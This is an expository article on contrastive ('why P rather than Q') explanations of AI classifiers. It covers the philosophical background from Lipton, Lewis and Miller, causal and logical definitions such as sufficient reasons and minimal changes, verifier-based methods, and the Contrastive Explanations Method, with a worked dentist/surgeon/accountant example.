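# Contrastive explanation of AI models: methods that answer "why this output rather than that one?"

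## What a "why this rather than that" question asks

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P happened and Q did not. For an AI model, P is an output the model gave, such as the label "dentist" for a short biography, and Q is another output it could have given. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. Both terms are now common in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable.

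Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) note in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* that speakers rarely state the foil, so listeners have to work it out from the situation. The right answer depends on which foil the asker has in mind. Miller (2018) discusses the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation. The asker may wonder why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth rather than Michael opened it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed. If the asker had expected her to turn on the air conditioning, the same answer explains nothing, even though the heat was a cause of her opening the door, because being hot is an equally good reason to do either.

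Philosophers often illustrate the same trap with the bank robber Willie Sutton. In the version retold in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018), a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading a good life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other establishments.

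### Lipton's difference condition and its rivals

Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) defends the view that to explain an event is to give its causes. This leaves open which causes to give, because an event has a great many and most of them would satisfy nobody. The choice also depends on who is asking. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton borrows the example of a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government's failure to stock food. Both are real causes. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stocked food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries.

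Lipton's difference condition turns this observation into a rule. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P and, in wording quoted by Miller, "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". Suppose Smith developed paresis, a paralysis that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones did not. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis. If both men had it, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it doesn't explain why he developed paresis and Jones did not. The reasoning follows John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic of the controlled experiment, which compares a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not and looks for an earlier difference between them.

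David Lewis had proposed a similar account in his 1986 essay *Causal Explanation*. On his view, an answer to a contrastive question gives information about the fact's causal history that would not have applied to the foil's history, had the foil occurred instead. Lewis visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains does not answer the question, because it would equally have drawn him to Oxford. Lipton objects that this test accepts too many causes. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would still be a cause of the Melbourne trip and would still have played no part in a trip to Oxford, so it would pass Lewis's test without explaining the choice. Lipton therefore requires an actual difference between the two cases, which here is that Monash invited Lewis and Oxford did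 not.

A more deflationary view is that "rather than Q" adds very little. Bas van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel had argued that every why-question contains a contrast, stated or not. Temple (1988), in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, replied that the plain and contrastive readings are equivalent. "Why P rather than Q?" then asks why P and not Q, and the explainer accounts for each half separately. Lipton criticizes a two-step version of this idea, which he calls the exclusion model, in which the explainer first explains P and then notes that P ruled out Q. The second step fails for Smith and Jones, since Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting it. The model also implies that whatever explains P rather than one foil explains P rather than any other, when in fact a cause may explain one contrast and not another. Suppose Johnson, who runs unusually well in thin air, wins a race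 at high altitude. The altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, who has no such advantage, but not why he won rather than Williams, if Williams is another high-altitude specialist.

A defender of Temple could reply that the second half of the conjunction accounts for this, because Christie and Williams lost for different reasons. That reply is harder to make for another of Lipton's examples, which Gijsbers examines at length. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also showing. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out. If an answer to the contrastive question always included an answer to the plain one, the contrastive question could never be easier to answer, but in this example it is.

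Gijsbers finds one reply successful. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed that to explain why P rather than Q is to explain P on the presupposition that one of the two happened. If we presuppose that Lipton saw one of the two plays, his taste is enough to explain why he saw the one he did. Gijsbers concludes that a contrastive explanation is part of a full explanation, which would list everything that made a difference to P and which nobody ever manages to give. The remaining dispute is about how to use the word "explanation". Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* likewise sets out the position that the debate is merely linguistic.

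An AI model is an unusual case for this argument because its engineers can in principle keep a complete record of one part of the causal history, the steps between input and output. For a large model, that record would contain billions of multiplications, and nobody could read it as an explanation. On either view, the practical problem is therefore to select the right part of the causal history.

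Lipton leaves several hard cases open, and two of them matter for AI. His condition works best when there are two actual cases to compare, as with Smith and Jones. When the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls, there is only one thermometer, so there is no second case in which to look for a missing cause. A question about one model and one input has the same problem. Lipton also gives no rule for contrasts with several differences, some favouring the fact and others the foil.

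### Miller's case for bringing the idea into AI

Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and identified findings he believed the field had missed. People select one or two causes from very many, find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and treat explaining as a kind of conversation. Above all, in Miller's reading, they want to know why one thing happened instead of another.

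Miller illustrates this with an imaginary system that classifies pictures of arthropods by features such as legs, eyes and wings. If a user asks why a picture shows a spider rather than a beetle, the system can cite the eight legs, since beetles have six. It need not mention eyes, wings or stingers, which would belong in a complete answer to "Why a spider?". Flies and beetles both have six legs, so to explain why a picture shows a fly rather than a beetle, the system can cite the number of eyes, which is five for a fly and two for a beetle in Miller's simplified table.

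To answer a contrastive question, a developer needs to find only the differences between two outcomes, and these may be few even when the output has many causes. The user's choice of foil also shows which part of the model puzzles them. Lipton makes a related point about a car that belches thick black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also cause the car to run normally, so a driver who removed one might only disable the engine. Explaining why the car smokes rather than running normally is far more likely to help with the repair.

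Someone has to supply the foil, however. The obvious default, "not P", loses the advantage of a contrastive question because, as Miller reports from Lipton, answering "Why P rather than not P?" means giving all the causes of P. Miller also criticizes earlier AI work that answered contrastive questions with two complete explanations, which leaves the user to find the difference. His claim that people ask only for contrastive explanations is less secure. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers he cites, hold that some why-questions have no foil and typically come from curiosity, and only experiments can show how people ask. Miller later restated the difference condition using structural causal models, which express each variable as a function of its causes.

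### A classifier with three possible answers

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a classifier predicts a person's occupation from four clues in a short biography: a medical degree (m), a mention of teeth (t), a statement that the person operates on patients (o) and a mention of a hospital (h). Each clue counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. One biography has m = 1, t = 1, o = 1 and h = 0. The classifier computes a score for each occupation and picks the occupation with the highest score.

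| Occupation | Formula | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 2m + 3t + 0.5o | 5.5 | 62.2% |
| Surgeon | 2m + 3o + h | 5.0 | 37.7% |
| Accountant | −m | −1.0 | 0.1% |

Machine-learning researchers call such raw scores logits. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For dentist, this gives e^5.5 / (e^5.5 + e^5.0 + e^−1), or about 0.622. The ratio of the fact's probability to the foil's depends only on the logit difference, which is the fact's logit minus the foil's. Dentist's logit is 0.5 higher than surgeon's, so dentist is about 1.65 times as probable. It is 6.5 higher than accountant's, which makes dentist about 665 times as probable.

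A user may ask why the model answered "dentist". The mentions of a degree, teeth and operating all raise the dentist score, so there is some reason to include each of them in the explanation.

When the question is why the model chose "dentist" rather than "surgeon", the degree seems irrelevant because it adds the same amount to both scores, just as the heat was a reason both for opening the door and for turning on the air conditioning. The operating is harder to place in the answer because it supports "dentist" a little but "surgeon" much more. The absence of a hospital from the biography may also be worth mentioning.

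If the question is why the model predicted dentist rather than accountant, the degree matters again, because it counts for dentist and against accountant. The model, the biography and the output are the same in each question.

Most models are too large to fit in a three-line table. A neural network passes its input through a series of stages called layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, and the lists in between are the network's hidden states. The logits are computed from the last hidden state. The usual kind of language model is a next-token predictor, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It takes a stretch of text and computes a logit for every token that could come next, so it is in that sense a classifier with many thousands of classes. Nobody can read the reasons for a logit directly from such a network, so researchers have developed tools to find them.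 One is the gradient, the rate at which a score changes when an input number changes slightly. For the dentist score and the teeth clue, the gradient is 3. Another is attribution, which divides an output score among the input features or among internal parts of the model.

Lewis argues that nobody can explain why a chance process had one result rather than another, because the history before the result would have been the same either way. Language models often draw the next token at random, in proportion to the softmax probabilities. If Lewis is right, we may be able to explain why one token scored higher than another, but not why the model then drew that token rather than the other.

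### Two outputs, two inputs, or a changed input

The questions about the dentist contrast two outputs for a single input. A user might instead ask why the classifier labelled one biography "dentist" and another "surgeon". Both outcomes have then occurred, each on its own input. Van Bouwel and Weber's typology, as reported by Miller, distinguishes contrasts between properties of one object from contrasts between objects. *Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"* (2022) illustrates the two with a friend who bought a house. The answer to why she bought a house rather than not buying one is that she had the money and thought it a good investment; if she had been poor, she would not have bought it. The answer to why she bought a house and the author did not is a difference between two actual people, namely that she has a real job and the author does not.

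Some recent work in AI deals with the second kind of contrast. In *Can You Tell the Difference?* (2025), the fact and foil are Alice and Bob, two individuals in a logical knowledge base. The explanation separates what is true of both from what is true only of Alice, such as her research funding.

Lipton thought the two sorts of contrast were closely connected. On his account, Jones stands in for a healthy Smith, and comparing the two men helps settle which parts of Smith's past to hold constant while imagining him well. Aizawa (2025), in *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, doubts that the connection holds as widely as Lipton supposed. In one maze experiment, a hungry rat ran to the food and a thirsty rat ran to the water. Both events happened, and the psychologist Edward Tolman explained them partly by something the rats had in common, a mental map of the maze, which a search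 for differences alone would have missed. Comparing two inputs to a model carries a further risk, since two real biographies differ in dozens of ways and most of those differences may not affect the model's output.

A counterfactual explanation, unlike a contrastive one, presents a changed input for which the model would have given another output. For the dentist, it would be an edited biography that the classifier labels "surgeon". *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods* distinguishes the two by purpose. Contrastive explanations justify why the output is not different, while counterfactual ones show how it could be changed. *Why this and not that?* (2025), a logical framework partly inspired by Lipton, also defines the two separately. The terms can be confusing because some authors call the foil itself "the counterfactual case". Miller uses "foil" for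 the outcome that did not happen and "counterfactual" for the imagined situation in which a cause is missing.

In practice the two kinds are easily confused. The software page *Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)* explains why a classifier called an iris "setosa" rather than "versicolor" by citing two measurements that fall below thresholds. It then restates this, "in other words", as a prediction that the classifier would have answered "versicolor" if both measurements had been above the thresholds. The prediction is a further claim, about a flower that nobody measured, and it needs to be checked separately.

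The occupation classifier's formulas contain an answer to "Why dentist rather than accountant?", even though no edit to a biography would change the output to "accountant". The accountant score never rises above 0 and the dentist score never falls below 0, so the best possible result for "accountant" is a three-way tie, which happens when all four clues are absent.

When a model has only two classes, most of these distinctions stop mattering, which may be why writers so often conflate them. Suppose a bank's model can only approve or refuse a loan. A refused applicant who asks "Why?" has only one foil among the outputs, which is approval. Any edit to the application that undoes the refusal produces an approval, so a counterfactual explanation cannot lead to the wrong class, and any other applicant whom the model treated differently was approved. The softmax probability of a refusal also depends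 only on the logit difference, so explaining that probability also explains the contrast. Citing the debts in the actual application still differs from describing an application with smaller debts, but the larger differences appear only with a third output, such as a referral to a loan officer. An edit that removes the refusal may then produce a referral, and a good answer to "Why refused?" may not explain why the model refused the loan rather than approving it.

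## Formal definitions in causal models and in logic

Lipton's difference condition requires two cases, but a question about one model and one input provides only one. Researchers can use a structural causal model to simulate the second case by changing some variables and recomputing the rest. Logic researchers instead treat the classifier as a formula and ask which feature values force its output. Both approaches yield definitions that a program can check.

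### Contrastive causes

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model fix the exogenous variables, and every other variable, called endogenous, has an equation that computes its value. For the occupation classifier, the text of the biography is exogenous, while the four clues and the predicted occupation are endogenous. The equation for the occupation computes three scores from the clues and picks the occupation with the highest score. To find out what the classifier would have predicted without the mention of teeth, we replace the equation for t with t = 0, leave the other equations unchanged and recompute.

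The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such replacements to define an actual cause. A set of variables, with their actual values, is a cause of an event if the event happened, other values for those variables would have prevented it (with further variables held at their actual values if necessary), and no smaller part of the set meets these conditions. The mention of teeth is a cause of "dentist", because without it the dentist score falls to 2.5 and "surgeon" wins with 5. The degree is not a cause, because removing it takes 2 points from both scores.

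Miller's 2018 paper *Contrastive Explanation* extends this definition to contrasts. It distinguishes two kinds of question. An alternative question, "Why P rather than Q?", concerns a single situation in which P happened and Q is hypothetical. A congruent question, "Why P here but Q there?", concerns two situations, one in which P happened and one in which Q happened.

The answer to an alternative question is a pair: some variables with their actual values, and the same variables with other values. The pair is a contrastive cause of P rather than Q if:

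1. the actual values are at least part of a cause of P;
2. Q did not happen;
3. the other values would be at least part of a cause of Q in some hypothetical situation that the model allows;
4. every variable in the pair has a different value on each side;
5. no larger set of variables meets these conditions.

The third condition creates the missing second case, and the fourth is the difference condition.

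Miller applies the definition to his imaginary arthropod classifier. In its table, bees and flies both have six legs and five compound eyes, but bees have a stinger and four wings, while flies have no stinger and two wings. The classifier outputs "unknown" for any combination not in the table, so every feature of a bee is a cause of the output "bee". Only the stinger and the wings are contrastive causes of "bee" rather than "fly". Removing the stinger alone would produce "unknown", but Miller proves that changing all the cited variables to the foil's values together produces the foil.

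For "dentist" rather than "surgeon", the contrastive causes are the mention of teeth (as against no mention) and the absence of any mention of a hospital (as against a mention). The mention of operating is excluded because it is not a cause of the fact. Removing it would leave the output at "dentist". For "dentist" rather than "accountant", the third condition fails because no biography makes "accountant" win outright, so there is no contrastive cause. Miller thinks the right reply to such a question is that the foil is infeasible.

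He also distinguishes causes from explanations. Following Halpern and Pearl, he defines an explanation relative to what the listener knows, so it cites only causes the listener was unsure of. If the classifier answers "unknown" rather than "spider" for a picture of a spider with seven legs, the explanation is that the picture shows seven legs and a spider needs eight.

Congruent questions are simpler to answer because Q actually happens in the second situation and does not have to be imagined. The actual values must be at least part of a cause of P in the first situation, the other values must be at least part of a cause of Q in the second, and the difference condition applies as before. Suppose another biography says only that the person operates. It scores 3 for surgeon and 0.5 for dentist, so the classifier outputs "surgeon". The two biographies differ in whether they mention the degree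 and the teeth, but only the mention of teeth is a contrastive cause. The definition excludes differences that have no effect on the output, whereas simply comparing the two inputs would include them.

The two situations may also involve different models. In one of Miller's examples, a classifier outputs "unknown" for a picture of a bee with five legs. An updated version also uses labels people have attached to the pictures, and it outputs "bee". The contrastive cause includes both the changed equation and the label. A user can also ask why an updated model still gives the same output.

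### Sufficient reasons and minimal changes

Miller's account assumes that the explainer knows the causal graph, whereas the logical approach needs only the function from inputs to outputs. Researchers write this function as a formula and pass it to an automated solver.

A sufficient reason, also known as an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. Let κ be the classifier, v the actual input and c the output. A set X of features is sufficient if κ(x) = c for every possible input x that agrees with v on X. X is a sufficient reason if it is sufficient and no proper subset of it is sufficient.

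*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features whose change can alter the output. For a classifier κ that assigns class c to input v, this is a set Y such that some input x agrees with v outside Y and κ(x) ≠ c, while no proper subset of Y allows this. The name "contrastive" is confusing because the definition includes no particular foil, and "minimal change" describes the idea better.

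With four binary clues there are only 16 possible biographies, so we can find both kinds of set by hand.

| Change to the biography | Dentist | Surgeon | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 5.0 | Dentist |
| Remove the degree | 3.5 | 3.0 | Dentist |
| Remove the teeth | 2.5 | 5.0 | Surgeon |
| Remove the operating | 5.0 | 2.0 | Dentist |
| Add a hospital | 5.5 | 6.0 | Surgeon |
| Remove the degree and the operating | 3.0 | 0.0 | Dentist |

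The only minimal changes are {teeth} and {hospital}, because changing the degree, the operating or both leaves the output at "dentist". The only sufficient reason is {teeth present, hospital absent}. With those two values fixed, the dentist score exceeds the surgeon score by 3 − 2.5o, which is at least 0.5.

Here the minimal changes are also the actual causes in Halpern and Pearl's sense. This holds for any classifier if its input features do not affect one another and the causal model has no variables between the features and the output. The minimal changes and the actual causes can differ when the causal model includes links between features, such as a degree that makes a mention of operating more likely.

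### Why the two are dual

The sufficient reason for "dentist" contains one feature from each minimal change. A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that, in general, the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal changes, and vice versa.

To see why, suppose we fix some features and let the others vary. The output can change only if some minimal change involves only the free features. Fixing a set of features therefore guarantees the output exactly when the set includes at least one feature from every minimal change. By the same reasoning, altering some features can change the output exactly when the remaining features do not contain a whole sufficient reason.

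Ignatiev and colleagues derive the theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems. The statement "the input is v and the output is not c" is a contradiction. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that keeps it contradictory, and a minimal change is a minimal set whose removal makes it consistent.

An input can have several sufficient reasons. For example, a model might output "dentist" for a biography that mentions a degree and teeth but neither operating nor a hospital. Removing the mention of teeth produces a tie between "dentist" and "surgeon", which counts here as a change of output. Adding both operating and a hospital changes the output to "surgeon", but adding only one of them leaves it as "dentist". The minimal changes are therefore {teeth} and {operating, hospital}, and the sufficient reasons are {teeth present, operating absent} and {teeth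 present, hospital absent}.

Because sufficient reasons and minimal changes are dual, a program that finds one kind of explanation can help find the other. Ignatiev and colleagues used this duality to list every sufficient reason and every minimal change for inputs from six standard datasets, using classifiers built from many small decision trees. On average, there were more minimal changes than sufficient reasons, but the changes involved fewer features, and many involved only one.

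Another experiment used a classifier trained to tell real images of handwritten digits from fakes generated by a neural network. For a real image of a 6, many of the single-pixel changes that flipped the classifier's output were at the edge of the image. The generating network tended to leave a few grey pixels there, and the classifier relied on this flaw.

### When the user names the foil

Both minimal changes to the dentist biography produce the output "surgeon", so neither answers the question "Why dentist rather than accountant?" Ignatiev and colleagues distinguish basic explanations, which allow the output to change to anything else, from targeted explanations, which must change it to the named foil. Every targeted explanation contains a basic one, but a targeted explanation may not exist even when a basic one does, as is the case here for "accountant".

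To compute a targeted explanation, a program first lets all the features vary and looks for any input that yields the foil. It then restores the features to their actual values one at a time, keeping each restoration only if some input still yields the foil. The features it could not restore form the explanation.

The duality theorem covers only basic explanations. Fixing enough features to rule out the foil can still leave a third class possible, in which case the fixed values do not guarantee the fact. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) handles a named foil by merging all the other classes into one. If a patient's diagnosis is disease type 2 and the question is why it is not type 0, the method explains the merged class "not type 0". The only alternative to that class is type 0, so the theorem applies again.

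If we require an outright win, every biography belongs to the class "not accountant". No change to a biography can leave that class, so its sufficient reason is the empty set, meaning that no clue is needed to rule out "accountant". But the degree favours "dentist" over "accountant", and someone who asked the question would probably want to know that. These logical definitions depend only on which class wins, so they leave out clues that widen the margin without deciding the winner.

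### A reason for P beside a reason for Q

A minimal change also leaves the user to work out why the actual values lead to the fact and the altered ones to the foil. In *Why this and not that?*, Tobias Geibinger and colleagues require an answer to "Why P but not Q?" to state both reasons. It consists of three formulas, θ, θ′ and χ:

- θ and χ together are true of the actual input and guarantee P and not Q;
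- θ′ and χ together guarantee Q and not P.

The formula χ contains what the two reasons share. The best of the qualifying triples is the one with the smallest total length or, if several tie, the one among them with the longest χ. In an explanation of why one animal is a dog and another a cat, "cannot fly" could appear only in χ, because it is true of both animals. It may still be needed to distinguish them from crows. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), which develops a similar idea for logical knowledge bases, gives a reason for building the two halves together: separate explanations of P and Q may have no features in common, which leaves the user with nothing to compare.

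Geibinger and colleagues define a version for each of Miller's two kinds of question. When there are two actual inputs, θ′ and χ must also be true of the second input. When there is only one, they propose finding either the shortest pair of reasons or the smallest change to the input.

For "dentist" but not "surgeon", one of the shortest pairs puts "operating" and "no hospital" in χ, "teeth" in θ and "no teeth" in θ′. Given that the person operates and the biography mentions no hospital, the mention of teeth makes the output "dentist", and without it the output would be "surgeon". Operating therefore has a sensible role as part of the background that would lead to "surgeon" if teeth were not mentioned. This pair leaves out the degree, but the smallest-modification version would include it, because θ and χ must then describe the entire input. An equally short answer contrasts "no hospital"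 with "hospital", given teeth and operating.

The shortest explanation can also be misleading. Geibinger and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak, and a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. A large white bird with a pouch, webbed feet and no grey wing is a pelican. The smallest modification that makes it a seagull removes the pouch and shrinks the bird. In the shortest pair of reasons, however, the reason for "seagull" is having no pouch, being small and having a grey wing. This reason uses the grey wing because it is one item, while a white body and webbed feet are two. But this bird already has the white body and webbed feet, so it would not need a grey wing to be a seagull.

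Finding these answers is hard even for simple propositional formulas. Geibinger and colleagues prove that deciding whether an answer of a given length exists is Σp2-complete for the two-input version. Unlike problems in the class NP, whose proposed solutions are easy to check, a Σp2-complete problem is hard even to check, because confirming that an explanation guarantees P may require a program to test every combination of values for the features the explanation leaves out. They prove the same result for simplified one-input versions, whose formulas only list feature values, but leave the general one-input versions open.

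Their own tests used decision trees three or four levels deep. One tree classified an iris as versicolor rather than virginica. The shared context was a petal length between 2.45 and 4.75 cm, and the difference was a petal width of at most 1.65 cm.

### How far exact methods reach

For a neural network, a program called a verifier does the checking by either proving that the output stays the same for all inputs in some region or finding an exception. This task is already NP-hard. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study the search for a smallest sufficient reason, which is Σp2-hard for general networks. The search is much easier for a network that adds up separate contributions from each feature, because the number of verifier calls grows only linearly with the number of features. But they prove that it becomes as hard as in the general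 case once contributions can depend on small groups of features, even with a fixed limit on group size.

Most researchers therefore settle for a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed, even if a smaller sufficient reason exists. They also let each pixel change by at most a small amount, ε. A minimal change then corresponds to an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the network classifies differently. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows that the duality still holds under this restriction. On the paper's largest network for handwritten digits, a parallel search with 30 processes took about 16 minutes per image, while the baseline search failed on every image within the four-hour limit. The average explanation contained 572 of the image's 784 pixels, far too many for a person to read as a reason.

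More recent work has made the search faster without removing this problem. *FAME*, by Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), replaces exact checks with bounds on the network's output that are faster to compute. Its explanations still guarantee the output, but they may include unnecessary features. On a small network for traffic signs, FAME found explanations averaging 322 features in about 7 seconds, compared with 338 features in 185 seconds for an established method, VeriX+. Boumazouza and colleagues also tested a compact network with five convolutional layers that recognizes everyday objects, on which exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory. FAME finished on every image they processed, but on average it could show only 241 of the 1,024 pixels to be unnecessary, leaving explanations of almost 800 pixels.

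Size also limits other logical methods. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, failed on most image tasks when each hidden layer had 200 neurons, although it did well on medical data. The paper's own method can produce formulas that take up hundreds of megabytes. All these networks are far smaller than a modern language model.

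Few of these methods let the user name a foil. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) allows this for a common type of network that divides the input space into regions and applies a linear formula in each. If no input in the original input's region can produce the foil, the algorithm looks for the nearest region where one can. The explanation is the set of constraints that separate the two regions.

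Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign, even if the network is closer to making the second mistake. Their tool, ViTaX, ranks pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the fact and the named foil. It then finds the longest run of top-ranked pixels for which a verifier can prove that changes of up to ε will not change the output to the foil. This guarantee can reassure an engineer about a dangerous confusion, but it does not identify a change that would produce the foil.

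## Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

In medicine, a pertinent negative is a missing symptom that counts against a rival diagnosis. A scoring guide for medical reasoning in *MedCEG* (2025) describes a patient with crushing chest pain whose heart trace points to a heart attack. The patient has no leg swelling and no pleuritic pain (pain from the lining of the lungs), and both absences make a blood clot in the lungs much less likely.

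Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, applied the medical idea of pertinent positives and negatives to AI with their Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM). Their example is a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever. These symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of chills and sputum makes flu likelier. CEM likewise explains a classifier's output by what is present in the input and what is absent. The pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself to produce the same output. The pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the output, and the explanation cites its absence.

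CEM searches numerically, using the network's gradients, so it can handle networks too large for a verifier. Unlike the exact methods of the previous section, it does not prove anything about the network.

### The two objectives

Let x₀ be the input and P the class the model gave it. Write s_P(x) for the model's score for P on an input x, and s_other(x) for the highest score of any other class. In the search for a pertinent negative, δ is the material added to the input, and CEM minimizes

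c · max{s_P(x₀ + δ) − s_other(x₀ + δ), −κ} + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖(x₀ + δ) − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

In the search for a pertinent positive, δ is the part of the input that remains after everything else has gone, and CEM minimizes

c · max{s_other(δ) − s_P(δ), −κ} + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

The first term is a hinge loss. For a pertinent negative, it measures how far the fact's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes. It falls as that gap narrows and reverses, and stops falling once another class leads the fact by κ, the confidence margin. For a pertinent positive, it stops falling once the fact leads every other class by κ. The number c sets the weight of this term relative to the others.

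The next two terms keep δ small. ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of δ's entries, and penalizing it drives many entries to exactly zero, so the explanation includes few features. ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared entries, and penalizing it discourages large individual entries.

AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input and then reconstruct it. It reconstructs an input poorly when the input differs from its training data, so the last term penalizes results that look unlike real data. Dhurandhar and colleagues set γ to zero when they have too little data to train a good autoencoder.

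CEM also restricts δ so that a pertinent positive may only delete from the input and a pertinent negative may only add to it. Without these rules, the explanation could cite features as present when the input lacks them, or as absent when it has them. The rules also distinguish CEM from the adversarial attacks it grew out of, which add and delete freely.

### How the solver works

CEM uses a projected version of an algorithm called FISTA (fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm). The search for a negative starts with δ = 0 and repeats four steps:

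1. Move δ a little in the direction that most reduces all the terms except β‖δ‖₁.
2. Shrink every entry towards zero by β, and set it to zero if it is no larger than β. With β = 0.1, an entry of 0.35 becomes 0.25, and an entry of 0.08 becomes 0.
3. Move any entry that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection, and it turns a forbidden deletion into no change.
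4. Begin the next round slightly further along in the direction of the last move, which speeds up the search.

The right value of c isn't known in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues start at 0.1 and run nine searches of 1,000 rounds each. If a search never achieves the required class, they multiply c by 10 for the next one. From all the rounds that achieved it, they keep the δ with the smallest size penalties. For a neural network, a smaller δ may exist.

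### The dentist biography again

The biography mentions a degree, teeth and operating, but no hospital. If we keep only the mention of teeth, the scores are 3 for dentist and 0 for both surgeon and accountant, so {teeth} is a pertinent positive. No other minimal selection works, because the degree alone gives a tie between dentist and surgeon, and keeping the mention of operating but not of teeth gives "surgeon". The only clue we can add is a hospital, which changes the output to "surgeon", so {hospital} is the pertinent negative. The full explanation is that the model answered "dentist" because the biography mentions teeth and does not mention a hospital.

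The logical sufficient reason also required the hospital to be absent, because it must hold however the other clues vary. A biography with teeth, operating and a hospital scores higher for surgeon (4) than for dentist (3.5). A pertinent positive is weaker, because it only has to hold when all the other clues are absent. Similarly, in the flu example, a cough, a cold and a fever suffice for flu only if the patient has no other symptoms.

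Combining the positive with the negative gives the sufficient reason here, but not always. Suppose a fifth clue, a mention of a scalpel, also added 1 to the surgeon score. Adding either a hospital or a scalpel would then change the output, so a minimal addition would contain only one of them. An explanation that cited only the missing hospital would not be sufficient, because a biography could satisfy it, mention a scalpel and be classified as "surgeon".

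CEM also treats features as continuous, which makes sense for the brightness of a pixel but not for whether a text mentions something. With a margin of κ = 1, the loss for the pertinent positive stops falling when the teeth clue reaches one third, since the dentist score is then 1 and the others are 0. The size penalties favor stopping there, which leaves an explanation containing a third of a mention of teeth.

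### Digits, invoices and brain scans

Dhurandhar and colleagues first explained a network that recognized handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. For one image of a 3, the pertinent positive was a set of bright pixels that looked like a 3. The pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the digit into a 5. For an image of a 4, the pertinent negative was a line across the top, which would have made it a 9.

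With the autoencoder, the strokes became thicker and easier to recognize. For an image of a 2, the explanation without the autoencoder kept only a small part of the tail, while the one with it kept a thicker tail and much of the curve. The network could classify the image as a 2 with the required confidence without those extra pixels, but they made the explanation more plausible to a human reader.

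The second experiment used a large corporation's invoices, which its approval team had labelled as low, medium or high risk. A three-layer network predicted these labels with 91.6% accuracy from features such as whether the vendor was registered with the company. Experts then judged the explanations for 45 invoices, 15 from each risk level. They accepted CEM's pertinent positives in 90.3% of cases and its pertinent negatives in 94.7%.

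For comparison, the experts judged two attribution methods. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network to the input features. Neither produces pertinent positives, so the researchers used the features each method rated as supporting the output. The experts accepted these in 86.6% of cases for LIME and 88.2% for LRP. With 45 invoices, the gap between CEM and LRP is about one invoice.

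The researchers found no good equivalent of pertinent negatives in attribution methods. Those methods can identify features that count against an output, but the features are present in the input, like the mention of operating in the biography, whereas a pertinent negative is a feature whose absence from the input supports the output. CEM's 94.7% therefore has no baseline. The experts also judged whether the reasons seemed suitable, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

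The third experiment is the weakest. Dhurandhar and colleagues used a one-layer network to distinguish 147 people with autism from 146 without, based on correlations between the activity of 200 brain regions. It was right about 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers examined explanations for ten people. In four of the five whom the network classified as autistic, the pertinent positives mostly involved the brain's visual network, while the pertinent negatives tended to involve the default mode network, which other studies have also linked to autism. The pattern was reversed in the other five. The researchers suggest that such explanations could help reduce diagnostic errors. But the explanations describe what the network relied on, and the network is too inaccurate to be a good guide to autism.

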